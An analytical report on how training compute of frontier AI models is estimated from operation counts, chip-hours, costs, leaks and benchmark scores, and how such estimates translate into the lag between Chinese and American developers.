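Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot built from Kimi K2, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, compared with 3.0 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2's pretraining. If Epoch AI used the same pretraining figure, it attributed about 29% of the total to later training.

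*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how best to split a fixed amount of compute between pretraining small language models on human chess games and reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% at small compute budgets to 32% at large ones. If reinforcement learning used 32% of a frontier model's training compute and an analyst counted only the rest, the true total would be about 1.5 times the estimate. For a Chinese model, correcting for this would shorten the look-back lag by about three months. This correction is only illustrative, since the chess models were tiny and companies may not choose the best split.

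An omission distorts the estimated lag only if it affects the two countries differently. If American and Chinese developers both spend a third of their compute on reinforcement learning and analysts leave it out for both, the compute ratio stays the same. Mixing methods can distort the ratio. If an analyst estimates a Chinese model's compute from its parameters and pretraining tokens, but an American model's from chip-hours for the entire training process, only the American total includes reinforcement learning, and China looks further behind than it is.

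### Synthetic data and teacher models

Developers also use AI models to write training text, and the compute for that work stays outside a training-compute total. Moonshot used a language model to rewrite some of Kimi K2's training text in different styles and from different perspectives. It tested the idea on an early version of Kimi K2, measuring accuracy on factual questions:

| Training text | Passes | Accuracy |
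|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.9% |

If the rewritten texts were about as long as the originals, the three options took roughly the same amount of training compute, even though the third first required a model to write ten new versions of the text.

The compute used in a forward pass sets a rough limit on this omission. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If a model of the same active size had written all of the training text, the writing would add about a third to the total. Reading originals of the same length would add at most another third. The addition for Kimi K2 was probably much smaller, because Moonshot rewrote only selected material and rewrote no collection more than twice.

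DeepSeek-V4 raises a similar problem in post-training. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for tasks such as mathematics, coding and following instructions. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists on text that this model had written itself. The specialists' training contributed to the final model's abilities, but Epoch AI's rule about including base models doesn't clearly cover it, because the specialists were teachers and not earlier versions of the final model. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether to count that compute, and counting it might put DeepSeek-V4-Pro above 10²⁵ FLOP.

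## Estimating compute from chips, running time, costs and leaks

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI rarely publish the parameter and token counts of their leading models, so analysts need another way to estimate the compute. If they know what hardware a developer used and for how long, they can multiply four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × utilization

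Epoch AI demonstrates the method on iGPT-L, one version of the image generator ImageGPT, which OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100, which has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization, the bottom of the usual range of 30% to 50%:

2,500 × 86,400 seconds × (125 × 10¹²) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

OpenAI didn't state the number format, so the 16-bit peak was also an assumption. Chips work faster on shorter numbers. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The uncertainty can be larger with older chips. The medical model MedBERT's developers reported using one V100 for a week, but didn't state the format or whether they used the chip's special circuits for matrix arithmetic. Those two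 details could change the estimate fourfold.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a cross-check

DeepSeek disclosed enough about V3 to allow both kinds of estimate. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2.788 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. The H800 has slower connections between chips but the same peak 16-bit speed as the H100. At that speed, the chips would perform 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.788 million chip-hours. The operation count for V3 is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the implied utilization is 33%, within the usual range.

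Zhao and colleagues later published V3's training speed, 272.8 billion tokens a day on 2,048 chips. At that rate, its 14.8 trillion training tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost the same as the 2.664 million the technical report gives for pretraining.

They also gave two figures for utilization, 38.9% and 43.7%. Both are higher than 33%, mainly because they include the arithmetic for attention. The higher one also counts comparisons between each token and the tokens after it, which the model ignores. The same training run can therefore have several utilization figures:

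| Peak speed per chip | Operations counted | Utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 989 trillion FLOP/s (16-bit) | Six per active parameter per token | 33% |
| 989 trillion FLOP/s (16-bit) | Including attention to earlier tokens | 38.9% |
| 989 trillion FLOP/s (16-bit) | Including attention to all tokens | 43.7% |
| 1,500 trillion FLOP/s (8-bit) | Six per active parameter per token | 23% |
| 1,979 trillion FLOP/s (8-bit) | Six per active parameter per token | 17% |

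Epoch AI got the 23% figure by assuming that DeepSeek had a slower version of the H800. Zhao and colleagues describe the faster version, and using its speed lowers the figure to 17%.

Typical utilization figures mostly describe 16-bit training, so they should be combined with a chip's 16-bit peak. This applies even to V3, although DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Combining the 8-bit peak with a typical utilization of 40% gives 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, 2.4 times the operation count. If the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, that error shortens China's look-back lag by between six and seven months.

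Chinese training runs may also have lower utilization because of their hardware. DeepSeek spread V3's experts over many chips, so the chips had to keep sending each other data. Epoch AI roughly estimated that, without special measures, sending tokens to their experts in the forward pass would have taken 11 days, and all such transfers together could have taken longer than the 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by overlapping communication with arithmetic and limiting each token to experts on at most four servers. Epoch AI assumed a utilization of only 15% to 35% when it estimated what two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on training. If an analyst assumes 40% for a Chinese cluster that runs at 25%, the compute estimate will be 1.6 times the true figure.

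The two methods agree, which is good evidence that DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other, but this doesn't independently confirm them because DeepSeek supplied both the chip-hours and the token count. If the company had halved both figures, the implied utilization would still be 33%.

Some people doubted the figures because V3 performs much better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which took about twice as much compute. Epoch AI attributed V3's advantage to better algorithms. It found no sign that DeepSeek had understated how much training V3 took, and thought the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design.

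### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek also gave the cost of training V3 as $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The cost therefore adds no information about compute beyond the chip-hours. Pretraining accounts for $5.328 million, training on longer sequences for $238,000, and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek said the total excludes earlier research and experiments.

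SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, said that quoting the figure as V3's full cost was like treating one item on a bill of materials as the whole bill. It was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. That hardware total doesn't show how large any one training run was, because DeepSeek also uses the same chips for experiments, other models and answering users.

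The $10,000 for post-training also leaves out work on another model. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on the outputs of a model from its R1 series, and the 5,000 chip-hours counted are far too few to include the training of R1 itself. Epoch AI estimated that the main phase of R1's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly a fifth of V3's pretraining. This estimate assumes the batch size from an earlier DeepSeek paper, and would halve if the real batch size was half as large. Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 cost about $1 million.

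When a developer discloses only a cost, analysts can estimate compute by dividing the cost by a price per chip-hour, then multiplying by the chip's peak speed and utilization. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, a million dollars pays for about 7 × 10²³ FLOP on H800s. Epoch AI used this approach for Mistral Large, a French model, with a cloud provider's prices. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had only comments from Anthropic suggesting a cost of "a few tens of millions of dollars". Its estimate, from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is too wide to show whether the model took less compute than GPT-4 or several times as much.

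### The distillation allegation

In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI called DeepSeek's cost figure misleading because it omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The three American agencies alleged that DeepSeek had systematically distilled American models since at least late 2024, in breach of the American companies' terms of use.

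China's foreign ministry called the allegation "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). China's Ministry of Commerce had responded to an earlier accusation about Kimi K3 in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. It denied that Chinese companies distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

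The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. Most of them, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek published V3 and its cost in December 2024, so their outputs could have gone into later versions but not into the run that cost $5.6 million. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are also on the list, were available in time for that run. The list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies give.

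If DeepSeek trained V3 on text written by American models, as alleged, V3's operation count would stay the same. Training on a token takes the same number of operations whether a person or a model wrote it, and the count excludes compute used to generate synthetic data. DeepSeek's chip-hours would not change either, because the text would have been generated on other companies' chips.

Tokens extracted from American models could add proportionally more to V3's training cost than to its training compute. The agencies allege that six Chinese companies together extracted "billions of tokens". If DeepSeek's share for V3 was ten billion, they would have cost $600,000 at $60 per million tokens, OpenAI's price for its o1 model in January 2025. That is about a tenth of the published training cost. If the American model had a trillion active parameters, generating the tokens would have taken 2 × 10²²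 FLOP, less than 1% of V3's training compute.

Distillation could explain part of V3's performance. If training on the outputs of American models made V3 much better, DeepSeek's own efficiency explains less of its performance, and V3's small compute total is a poorer guide to what a developer could achieve without such outputs.

### LongCat-2.0 and the unnamed chips

Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat-2.0 model on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips, but it didn't name the chips. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, Cunningham (2026) tested whether the claim was plausible.

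He started with an operation count. LongCat-2.0 has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses an average of about 48 billion for each token, and Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is about the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and half the estimate for GPT-4. The calculation uses the average number of active parameters, because the number varies from 33 to 56 billion with the difficulty of the text. Using 33 billion would give 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and using 56 billion would give 1.2 × 10²⁵.

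Cunningham then inferred the type of chip from its memory. Meituan had written that its chips had less memory than the H800, which has 80 gigabytes, and that this was the main bottleneck. That rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and its 950 series, which has at least 112. The older Ascend 910B fits, with 64 gigabytes, though Cunningham acknowledged that Meituan might have used a comparable chip from another Chinese company.

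*Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) lists the 910B's peak speed as 376 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers. Cunningham used a utilization of 30%, the figure Huawei had reported for training Pangu Ultra on about 6,000 Ascend chips. At that rate, 50,000 chips would need 21 days of uninterrupted work. Large clusters lose time to failures and restarts, so he assumed training made progress for only 40% to 75% of the elapsed time, which stretches the run to between 28 and 52 days. His central estimate was 33 days. An analyst who has only calendar dates for a training run needs the same correction, because the basic formula assumes the chips run continuously.

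A run of about a month is feasible, so Meituan's account is believable. But this doesn't confirm the compute estimate, because Cunningham calculated the running time from the operation count. Meituan published neither the actual duration nor the utilization. If the chips were faster than the 910B, the run would have been shorter with the same operation count.

Without the token count, the number of chips would have given a poor estimate of training compute. An analyst who knew only that Meituan had 50,000 chips, and assumed an uninterrupted 90-day run at 30% utilization, would have estimated 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the 910B or 8.8 × 10²⁵ for the 910C. These estimates are about four and nine times the operation count, and either would have put LongCat-2.0 above every Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of runs over 10²⁵ FLOP.

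Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it used to train Kimi K3, so Cunningham combined K3's 104 billion active parameters with LongCat's 35 trillion tokens and estimated about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simple rule gives 2.2 × 10²⁵. Using LongCat's token count is reasonable, since Alibaba and DeepSeek used 36 and 33 trillion tokens for their largest recent open models, but it is still a guess about the most important unknown.

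### GPT-4, Grok 3 and Grok 4

For some of the most important American models, analysts have to rely on leaks and remarks by executives. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-4's size, training data or hardware, so Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP relies on second-hand reports of the type and number of chips and the length of the run. Any error in these inputs carries over to the estimate. If the reports overstate both the number of chips and the running time by 50%, the estimate is 2.25 times the true figure.

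One partial check on the leaked estimate of GPT-4's compute comes from the American company Inflection, which reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% as much compute as GPT-4. Inflection had earlier reported 10²⁵ FLOP for Inflection-2, and Epoch AI assumes that the newer, better model took at least as much. GPT-4 would then have taken at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to the leaked estimate. However, Inflection was a competitor of OpenAI and may have based its comparison on the same leaks.

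Epoch AI grades the figure "Likely" in its database, but its guide to estimation uses GPT-4 as its example of a "Speculative" estimate. The "Likely" grade is defensible because the figure roughly agrees with Inflection's statement.

The Grok 3 estimate of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP has a more direct source because xAI and its owner, Elon Musk, spoke publicly about the training. Musk said that pretraining took ten times as much compute as Grok 2, according to *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon* in Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware inferred from the timing that xAI had used its Colossus cluster, with about 100,000 H100s.

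Musk's multiple alone gives a lower figure of 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.0 × 10²⁵ for Grok 2. At 40% utilization, 100,000 H100s would take 88 days to perform that much computation and 135 days to perform 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two estimates could differ because of rounding in Musk's statement, training after pretraining, or an error in the Grok 2 estimate, which also rests on company statements.

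Epoch AI nevertheless labels the Grok 3 estimate "High-precision", the same label it gives to Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta published the parameter and token counts. The label seems generous for Grok 3, because a chief executive's round number, given while promoting a product, is weaker evidence than a technical report, even though he was in a position to know.

The estimate for Grok 4 relies less directly on published data. Epoch AI, which describes xAI's public statements as "often vague", started from what it knew about Grok 3 and assumed how much xAI had scaled up the training. This gave 246 million H100-hours at a cost of about $490 million. Epoch AI's compute estimate of about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would require those chips to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above the usual range, or at 29% of their 8-bit peak. The chip-hour and compute estimates are therefore easier to reconcile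 if xAI trained at least partly with 8-bit numbers.

Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported xAI's statement that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. Estimating Grok 4's total from this ratio requires knowing what share of Grok 3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP went to reinforcement learning. Assuming pretraining stayed the same size, Grok 4 took 5.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP if that share was 1%, and 8.7 × 10²⁶ if it was 10%. The "Speculative" grade for Grok 4 is appropriate because the total depends on this unknown share.

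These uncertainties affect the measures of the gap differently. Lowering the compute estimate for Grok 3 from 4.6 × 10²⁶ to 3.0 × 10²⁶ reduces its ratio to GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list, from about 13 to 8 and shortens the catch-up time. It doesn't change the look-back lag, because American developers had already passed GLM-4-Plus's level before Grok 3. That lag depends more on older models such as GPT-4, which show when American developers reached the compute that Chinese developers use now.

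### The DeepSeek transcript

In July 2026 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, privately answered investors' questions for about four hours, and a transcript soon circulated online. According to Cunningham, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. Bloomberg's report suggests that the transcript is at least partly genuine, but doesn't verify any of its numbers.

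Liang's four-to-one ratio is reasonable for answering users, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. For training large models, Cunningham estimates that one Nvidia GB300 does the work of eight to ten Huawei chips. At that ratio, DeepSeek's allocation is equivalent to only 1,600 to 2,000 GB300s.

The allocation gives a rough upper bound on what DeepSeek could train with these chips. If all 16,000 were Ascend 910Cs, with a 16-bit peak of 752 trillion FLOP/s, and ran at 30% utilization for 90 days without interruption, they could perform 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is almost three times the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A run of Grok 4's estimated size would take them more than four years, so these chips alone could not have produced one.

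The bound doesn't show that DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on Huawei chips. DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, three months before the meeting with investors, and Liang's reported remark doesn't establish when the chips arrived. He mentioned Huawei's 950 series, but one version, the 950DT, wasn't due until late 2026. Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of V4's training, but that could mean only post-training. Cunningham concluded that 16,000 chips could plausibly handle DeepSeek's users and much of its post-training, and that the evidence doesn't establish where pretraining took place. DeepSeek also has Nvidia chips, so the Huawei allocation doesn't limit its total compute.

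The difference between capacity and use grows with the number of chips. Blablová and Rahman calculated that the Ascend chips Huawei aimed to make in 2025 could in theory perform about 10²⁸ FLOP a year, nearly 300 times the estimate for GLM-4-Plus. But dozens of developers share those chips and use many of them to answer users. The same caution applies to American companies. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated how many GPT-4-scale runs the largest site could complete in a month. A company could use the same number of chips for one enormous run, hundreds of experiments, or serving customers.

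## Inferring compute from test scores when little is disclosed

When a developer discloses neither a model's size and training data nor the chips and time used to train it, analysts can still roughly estimate its training compute from its test scores, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI calls this method imputation. It used the method to estimate the compute of GLM-4-Plus, the largest Chinese training run on its mid-2025 list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP.

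### How the method works

To estimate a model's undisclosed training compute, Epoch AI first collects its scores on many benchmarks, along with the scores of models whose training compute is known, such as Llama 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4. The benchmarks include MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions.

It then fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. Scores stay low while a test is too hard, climb as compute grows, and level off near full marks. In its simplest form, the curve is:

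score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and s sets the steepness. Solving for x gives the compute that matches the undisclosed model's score:

x = m + ln(score / (1 − score)) / s

Suppose models score 50% on a test with 10²⁴ FLOP and 88% with 10²⁵. A score of 65% then corresponds to 2.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 67% to 2.3 × 10²⁴. Near full marks, scores rise more slowly with compute, so a two-point difference in score corresponds to a much larger difference in compute. A score of 95% corresponds to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 97% to 5.5 × 10²⁵. Yet a two-point difference in score can have nothing to do with the model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that scores often depend heavily on details such as the prompt, and that some benchmarks contain many errors.

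Each benchmark gives a separate compute estimate, and Epoch AI takes the median so that one outlier can't determine the result. If Epoch knows something about the developer's hardware, it can combine that with the scores, as it did for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

The result also depends on which known models are used to fit the curve. For the leading models of 2024, Epoch AI kept only known models that scored at least as well for their compute as the Llama 3 family, because it expected models such as GPT-4o to be more efficient than Llama 3. Including less efficient models would have made the estimates too high. But the filter makes estimates too low for developers that use compute inefficiently, because their models score worse than the curve predicts for their compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) names Grok 3, Grok 4 and ByteDance's Doubao-pro as probably inefficient for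 their size.

### The models Epoch AI filled in

Of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list, 25 have a compute figure. Epoch AI imputed seven of those figures from test scores:

| Model | Developer | Imputed compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
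| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |

Cost information allows a rough check on three of the imputed figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, the imputed compute would cost about $50 million, which is consistent with his statement.

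The imputed compute for GPT-4.5 looks too low. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the model's pretraining cost at around $200 million. On the same assumptions, that would pay for 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice the imputed amount.

Zhipu AI's spending suggests that the compute inferred from GLM-4-Plus's test scores may be too high. The company, now called Z.ai, disclosed its research spending when it listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu (2026) used this disclosure in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to estimate that the company spent $216 million on computing for research and development between mid-2024 and mid-2025, of which 12.3%, or about $27 million, went to final training runs. At $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilization, the middle of the range they assumed, training GLM-4-Plus with the inferred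 compute would have cost about $80 million. The comparison isn't conclusive, because GLM-4-Plus came out in August 2024, just before the releases they counted, and the spending figure leaves out hardware that the company owned. But it would be surprising if one model had cost three times as much to train as all of the next year's releases together.

### Testing the method on models with known compute

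Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out some models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the rest, and estimating the compute of those left out. On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If the GLM-4-Plus estimate is wrong by a factor of 2.2, the true value is about 1.6 × 10²⁵ or 7.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fivefold error could put it below 10²⁵.

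Epoch AI published these results for models that it left out one at a time:

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Imputed compute (FLOP) | Imputed ÷ known |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 0.7 |

The method overestimated training compute for all three Chinese models and underestimated it for the American one. If that pattern held generally, imputation would make China's lag look smaller than it is. The Chinese estimates are too high by a factor of 2.1 on average (geometric mean). Dividing the GLM-4-Plus estimate by 2.1 gives 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the estimate for GPT-4. This correction lengthens the look-back lag by five to six months if the leader's compute grows fivefold a year. If the Chinese and American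 figures are both imputed, the two errors could combine and make the American-to-Chinese compute ratio about a third of its true value.

Three models are too few to establish such a bias. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, all three estimates would be too high one time in eight. Two of the three models came from the same company, and the error for Qwen-2 is negligible. The large error for DeepSeek-V2 may be due more to its mixture-of-experts design, which gets more performance from the same compute, than to its country of origin.

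Another of Epoch AI's tests weakens the case by showing that the method can overestimate training compute for American models too. When Epoch AI left out the whole Llama 3 family, the method overestimated compute for the 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of 3.2 and for the 405-billion-parameter model by a factor of 1.2.

Any such bias had little influence on the two-year gap that Epoch AI published in January 2025. Epoch AI considered its 11 imputed values too speculative for the main database at the time, but reported that including them made no noticeable difference to the results. A few bad estimates usually have little effect on a trend fitted to dozens of models. The date when China first reached a given level of compute is more sensitive to such errors, because it can depend on GLM-4-Plus alone.

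### Reasoning models

Epoch AI doesn't use this method for reasoning models such as o1, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The extra writing raises their scores but uses compute during answering, not training. A reader commenting on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* pointed out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 50 points with reasoning and 41 without it on an index that averages ten benchmarks. Imputing training compute from those scores would give two estimates for the same model.

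Teaching a model to reason also takes little compute for the improvement it brings. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning techniques cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold, although the data were limited and the reduction varied between benchmarks. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks and probably took less compute to train, so a curve fitted to older models would have ranked their training compute in the wrong order. Overestimating a Chinese reasoning model's training compute tenfold would shorten the estimated look-back lag by about 17 months.

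Test scores can still indirectly affect the estimate for a reasoning model. Epoch AI gives a "speculative guesstimate" of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for o1, ten times its estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Epoch assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and added relatively little compute. But the GPT-4o figure is inferred from test scores, so the tenfold gap between o1 and DeepSeek-R1 partly depends on those scores.

### Improving efficiency

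Developers keep finding ways to reach the same score with less compute, so a curve fitted to last year's models overestimates the compute used to train this year's. For this reason, Epoch AI didn't impute a compute value for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

The size of the error depends on how fast efficiency improves, which is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 6-fold a year. They measured how capability rises with compute within three generations of Llama models, then attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better algorithms and data. The three generations gave different slopes, and the possible rates ranged from no improvement to 50-fold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* instead tracks the least compute that had been enough for each level of performance between 2023 and 2025, and finds that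 it fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

If the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, a curve that is one year out of date gives compute estimates six times too high, which makes China's look-back lag appear about 13 months shorter. The compute needed can fall even faster. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about a tenth of the compute, and scored higher. Reasoning training explains part of the improvement, but even the base models, which didn't have it, scored very similarly.

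Correcting for improving efficiency is possible in principle, but the compute estimate then depends mostly on the assumed rate of improvement. On the scale used by Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, has 1.77. If efficiency had not improved, their average slope would imply that GPT-4o took 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Assuming a sixfold improvement each year lowers the estimate to 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's imputed value of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP lies between the two.

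### Training on other models' outputs or for the test

A model trained on a stronger model's answers can score far above what its own training compute would suggest. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from R1. Epoch AI estimates that the resulting models needed several times less pretraining compute than ordinary models would have to reach their GPQA scores, and orders of magnitude less to reach their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 83.9% on MATH, not far below R1's 97.3%, but only 33.8% on GPQA, where R1 got 71.5%. Taking the median across benchmarks helps only if few of the scores are inflated.

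Distillation could bias a comparison between countries if Chinese developers distil other companies' models more than American developers do. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic says that MiniMax alone extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. But American companies also train small models on the outputs of their own larger ones, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. Distilled models are hard to exclude because developers often don't disclose how they made their training data. Ho and colleagues excluded the ones they could identify.

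Training on test-like material also raises scores with little extra compute. Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, and test questions can end up in the training data by accident. Both probably become more common the longer a benchmark has been in use.

### Circular comparisons

Epoch AI warns against using imputed values to study how compute relates to benchmark scores. The method assigns a model the compute that is typical for its scores, so the model always appears to have typical efficiency. If DeepSeek had disclosed nothing about V2, the method would have estimated its compute at 4.6 times the real figure, hiding its unusual efficiency.

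The same problem affects comparisons between a compute lag and a capability lag. GLM-4-Plus and GPT-4o have almost equal imputed values, 3.6 and 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because they did about equally well on the tests. These values are not independent evidence about their training runs. If an analyst used them to calculate a compute lag and found that it matched the capability lag, the two would agree because both were derived from test scores. Epoch AI has recorded the estimation method for 1,449 models in a column of the database, so users can filter out the imputed values.

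### Whether Epoch AI still uses the method

Epoch AI still describes imputation in its documentation, and its *Changelog*, last updated in July 2025, records no decision to drop it. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed reported benchmark scores as one possible basis for "Speculative" estimates.

The method is of little use, though, for the leading models of 2026. Most of them are reasoning models, which Epoch AI excludes, and the 2024 models with known compute are too old to give a fair curve. In March 2026, Denain and Wu lacked compute figures for some Chinese models, so they estimated a range for each. The widest range was for MiniMax's video generator Hailuo 02, which they thought had cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. They judged the estimate reasonable because the Hailuo models brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue.

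## Converting compute estimates into months behind

Converting a compute ratio into months requires a growth rate, and China's growth rate gives a different answer from the leader's.

### The formulas

Let R be the compute ratio and g the factor by which a country's compute frontier grows in a year. To reach the leader's present level, Chinese compute has to grow R-fold. After T years it has grown by a factor of g(China)ᵀ, so T has to satisfy g(China)ᵀ = R. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

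catch-up time = ln R / ln g(China)

For the look-back lag, the analyst runs the leader's growth backwards until its compute is R times smaller than it is today:

look-back lag = ln R / ln g(leader)

Both answers are in years. In the earlier example of countries A and B, R was 16, and A's compute grew fourfold each year while B's doubled. The catch-up time is therefore ln 16 / ln 2 = 4 years, and the look-back lag is ln 16 / ln 4 = 2 years.

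The first-match lag requires no formula. If compute grows smoothly in both countries, the look-back lag is the first-match lag of the leading model that the trailing country has just matched, and the catch-up time is the first-match lag that a leading model released today will eventually have. In the example, the first-match lags so far are one and two years. If the trends hold, B will take three years to match A's model from last year and four to match A's newest.

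The lag grows whenever the leader's compute grows faster. For each year that passes, the look-back lag changes by this many years:

1 − ln g(China) / ln g(leader)

If the two growth rates are equal, the result is zero and the lag stays the same.

### The January 2025 regression

Epoch AI got the growth rates for its January 2025 comparison by fitting trend lines to 49 Chinese language models and 60 from elsewhere, each among the ten largest in its group at release. It used log-linear regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of training compute:

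log₁₀(compute) = a + b × (time in years)

Compute that grows by the same factor every year forms a straight line when its base-10 logarithm is plotted against time in years. If the line's slope is b, the yearly growth factor is 10ᵇ, so a slope of 0.46 means 2.9-fold growth a year and 0.68 means 4.8-fold.

One straight line might not suit the whole period, so Epoch AI also tried lines with one breakpoint, a date at which the slope changes. In some versions the line could also jump at the breakpoint. Epoch rejected downward jumps as implausible for a compute frontier. It tried a breakpoint in every month that left at least ten models on each side, and kept the one with the lowest score on the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC. In its usual form for this kind of regression, the score is:

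BIC = n × ln(average squared error) + k × ln n

Here n is the number of AI models and k is the number of values the fit has to estimate. A more flexible line always fits the data at least as well, so the second term penalises flexibility. With 49 models, each additional value raises the second term by 3.9, so it is worth including only if it lowers the first term by more than that.

The choice between a plain line, a line with a bend and a line with a jump depended on the same score, unless two scores differed by less than 2. In that case, the type with the smaller cross-validation error was chosen. Cross-validation means repeatedly fitting the line to nine-tenths of the data and testing it on the rest. If the errors were within 5% of each other, the simplest type was chosen.

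For China, this procedure selected a line that bends in October 2021, with compute growing 2.9-fold a year afterwards. For the rest of the world, it selected a line with no bend and growth of 4.8-fold a year. At 2.9-fold a year, Chinese models would take about two years to reach the January 2025 level of the rest-of-world trend line.

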